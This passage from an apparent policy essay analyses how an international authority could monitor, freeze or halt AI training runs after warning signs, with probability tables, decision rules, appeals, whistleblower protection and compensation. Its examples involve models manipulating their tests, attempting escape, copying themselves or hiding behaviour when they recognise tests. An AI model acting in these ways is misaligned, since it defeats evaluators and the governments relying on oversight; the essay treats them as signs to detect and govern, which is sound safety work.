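But the two signs may have a common cause. A badly designed test environment could lead a harmless model to manipulate its tests and try to escape, for example if the model concludes that everything around it is simulated. Suppose that among models that manipulate their tests, 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the harmless ones also try to escape. In 1,000 runs, test manipulation would appear in 16 dangerous runs and 98 harmless ones. On average, 14.4 of those dangerous runs and 49 of those harmless ones would also include an escape attempt. The chance of danger after both signs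 would be 14.4/63.4, or 23%, which is too low for a general halt.

Before ordering a general halt, the authority should therefore ask the evaluators how often a harmless model that shows one sign would also show the other, rather than simply count the signs.

By the same figures, freezing a run is worthwhile even if the report of test manipulation has only about a one-in-three chance of being correct. But once evaluators have confirmed the manipulation, a general halt is justified only if a report of an escape attempt has at least about a 64% chance of being correct. An authority should therefore freeze a run first and check afterwards, but confirm both signs before ordering a general halt.

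These answers depend heavily on the assumed loss and base rate. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time and treats the two signs as independent.

| Assumption | Justified after one sign | Justified after two signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Monitoring and freeze (14%) | All three measures (57%) |
| Loss of 100 units | Monitoring only (14%) | Monitoring and freeze (57%) |
| Loss of 10,000 units | All three (14%) | All three (57%) |
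| Base rate of 0.2% | Monitoring only (1.6%) | Monitoring and freeze (11%) |
| Base rate of 10% | All three (47%) | All three (88%) |

A loss of about 2,700 units would be enough to justify a general halt after one sign. Nobody can estimate the loss from an AI catastrophe that precisely, so the calculation can't settle the argument, but negotiators can use it to find which assumption they disagree about.

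### Should early signs justify a general halt?

Those who would halt early argue that there may be little time between the first clear sign and an irreversible disaster. Wagman warns that intervention may come too late once a model can copy itself or evade control. Scher and colleagues add that AI systems able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much less likely and less deadly accidents.

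That 10% is not a base rate for a single training run, however. Spread evenly over 100 large runs, it would give each a risk of about 0.1%. One sign as good as the one in the example would raise that risk to 0.8%, and two independent signs would raise it to about 6%. With a loss of 1,000 units, as the example assumes, even two signs would justify only a freeze. But that loss is about seven times the cost of a general halt, and human extinction would be vastly worse. With a loss of 10,000 units, two signs would again justify a general halt.

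The main argument against an early general halt is that the signs may be misleading. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign the letter from the 400 scientists. According to Infostart, he thinks the recent safety incidents mainly reveal engineering errors, not a threat to human existence. If he is right, a series of incidents may all result from the same careless engineering, and should raise the estimated danger much less than it appears to. An engineering error can still be dangerous if it lets a capable model escape.

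Even when two good, independent signs put the chance of danger at 57%, 43 of every 100 general halts would be false alarms. Each would delay useful products and research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and markets, and create some risk of authoritarian control.

A rival could also abuse the rule. Under the MIRI draft, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse to approve the other country's training run, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the inspector was really concerned or wanted to slow a competitor.

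A halt that only some countries obey would also prevent less harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In the worked example, if other countries' training cancelled half the benefit of a general halt, the threshold for halting would double to 75%, and two independent signs would no longer be enough to reach it.

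Public opinion may favour caution. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But respondents weren't asked what they would give up to slow it down, and a slowdown would also need support in China.

One early sign is a strong reason to freeze a single run, which is fairly cheap and easy to reverse. It is a much weaker reason for a general halt, unless the possible loss or the base rate is far higher than in the example. Governments that expect such a high risk have less reason to wait for signs, and a standing limit on training would suit them better.

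### Who decides, and for how long

The next table is a possible draft. Its time limits are starting points for negotiation, not results of the calculation.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and closer monitoring | Report of any listed sign | Automatic | 30 days |
| Freezing the flagged run | Credible report of a listed sign | The authority's director | 7 days, or 30 if evaluators confirm the sign |
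| General halt | Two confirmed signs with little overlap | The director at first, then the member governments | 30 days, then renewals of up to 90 days |

Monitoring can start automatically because starting it by mistake does little harm. The more severe measures need a person who can consider unexpected circumstances, but that person should have to explain in writing any decision not to act.

WHO's experience supports letting one director make the first decision, because a director can act within hours and the affected country cannot block the decision. Scher and colleagues give governments much more control. In their draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently cancel a pause on one of its own developers.

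The developer's government should get a hearing on a freeze but no veto over it. A council that includes countries without a leading AI developer could overturn the director's decision by majority vote. If the council contained only the United States and China, the outcome for a developer would depend on its country's main rival.

A general halt, by contrast, would achieve little unless both countries took part. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten the training limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the governments would have to approve the change. The same arrangement would suit a general halt, because it would give scientists time to investigate without letting an official stop an entire industry indefinitely.

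The director couldn't give orders directly to a company in another country, so each government would need a law to enforce the director's orders. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect under conditions set beforehand and allow temporary restrictions, which courts would oversee. A company would then have to stop training even if its managers disagreed with the director.

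Neither leading power seems ready to accept this. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The two governments might start with mutual notification, which is far less demanding, and keep the rest of the rule ready for a crisis.

Time limits matter because a temporary measure can easily become permanent. The polio emergency has lasted more than eleven years through repeated extensions. Scher and colleagues propose pausing a worrying run until the technical body considers it safe, with no end date. Each renewal should instead require a new probability estimate and a new comparison with the cost of the halt, which grows over time.

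### Appeals

A developer needs a way to challenge a freeze before the delay ruins its business. The courts took nearly nine years to resolve the Ontake case, so a specialist panel would have to hear the challenge instead and decide within days. The MIRI draft sets a timetable for disputes between countries. A government accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The accusing government can then take the matter to the council.

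The freeze should stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise any developer could cancel it by filing one. The panel would check whether the sign was on the list, whether the evaluators followed the rules and whether the director considered the important evidence. It would not have to prove that the model was safe or dangerous, which may be impossible in ten days.

The panel should also be able to penalise abuse. A government that accuses a rival would have to submit its evidence, and could temporarily lose the right to make complaints if it knew the evidence was false. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, or governments would hesitate to report what they found.

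### Lifting a freeze or a halt

A freeze should end when the chance of danger falls below 5%, the threshold for starting one. In the worked example, this could happen quickly. If evaluators confirmed test manipulation but a thorough search found no escape attempts, the chance of danger would fall from 14% to about 3.5%.

That result is reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the tests and hide its behaviour. The authority should therefore require an explanation of what caused the warning sign, as well as clean results. If a flawed training task caused it, the developer could repair the task and resume training from a copy saved before the problem appeared, under closer monitoring. If nobody can find the cause, the developer should have to wait longer and pass tests that its staff haven't seen.

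A general halt could end in stages, starting with smaller runs. The longer pause based on chips would be much harder to reverse, because once training chips had been phased out, companies would have to manufacture new ones before they could resume at full scale. Cheating would be difficult for a country, but so would correcting a mistaken halt. Supporters of the longer pause suggest keeping some training chips in internationally governed research centres.

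### Reviewing the rule

Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years and acknowledge that this may be too slow. The training pauses of 2026 all fell within a few months, and OpenAI revised its rules several times in that period. It would be more realistic to hold a review every year and another after every freeze or general halt.

Reviewers should examine a sample of signs that led to no action and the results of further tests on an isolated copy of each suspicious model. They should be able to relax the rule as well as tighten it. A sign that appears in 50 harmless runs and no dangerous ones may belong only on the monitoring list. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can already update the computing thresholds in EU law without a full vote in Parliament. An AI authority would need similar freedom to change technical details, but governments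 would still have to approve changes to its powers.

### Protecting people who report a danger

Many signs will be visible only to people inside the company, who may lose their jobs for reporting them. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and their families if they report credible information in good faith. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, provide confidential reporting channels and offer asylum if needed. Contracts that forbid such reports would be unenforceable. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to protected reporting channels, so governments could introduce them before agreeing on the rest of a halt.

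Good faith should mean that people believed what they reported and did not hide evidence against it, even if they turn out to be wrong. If each sign has a 14% chance of indicating danger, 86 of every 100 correctly reported signs will turn out to be harmless, and evaluators who expect punishment for those will stop reporting signs.

Protection should also cover evaluators who carefully conclude that a model is safe, even if a disaster follows. If only warnings were protected, evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate risks, as officials in Italy suspected scientists of doing after the L'Aquila verdict. The protection would not cover anyone who invented a result or accepted money to change one.

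Scher and colleagues consider paying people who report violations, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Replacing lost wages would be easier to defend than a large reward, and would give people less reason to make a false report.

### Compensating a halted developer

A developer that honestly reports a warning sign may lose weeks of work, while a rival that hides one continues. Countries that report epidemics face the same unfairness. Compensation would reduce what a developer loses by reporting. Scher and colleagues mention it only in connection with the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. They raise such takings as a possible way to gather AI chips into monitored sites, but a temporary freeze might not count as taking property.

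A fund could pay for chips and staff left idle by a freeze, but only if the developer reported the warning sign promptly, preserved the evidence and obeyed the freeze. A developer that hid the sign would receive nothing and pay a fine. The fund should not cover every loss, because developers could become careless if they knew someone else would pay for a freeze, and nobody can reliably calculate the profits that a delayed model would have earned.

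Developers could finance the fund through a levy on large training runs. In the worked example, the authority would freeze 114 of 1,000 runs at a cost of 20 units each, or 2,280 units in total. If developers bore the whole cost, they would pay a levy of about 2.3 units per run, slightly more than twice the cost of monitoring one run.

The levy would not work for a general halt, because nearly every contributor would need money at the same time. Governments would then have to decide whether taxpayers should help. They would have a stronger case for supporting small companies that might go bankrupt than for compensating the largest developers, whose main rivals would also have stopped.
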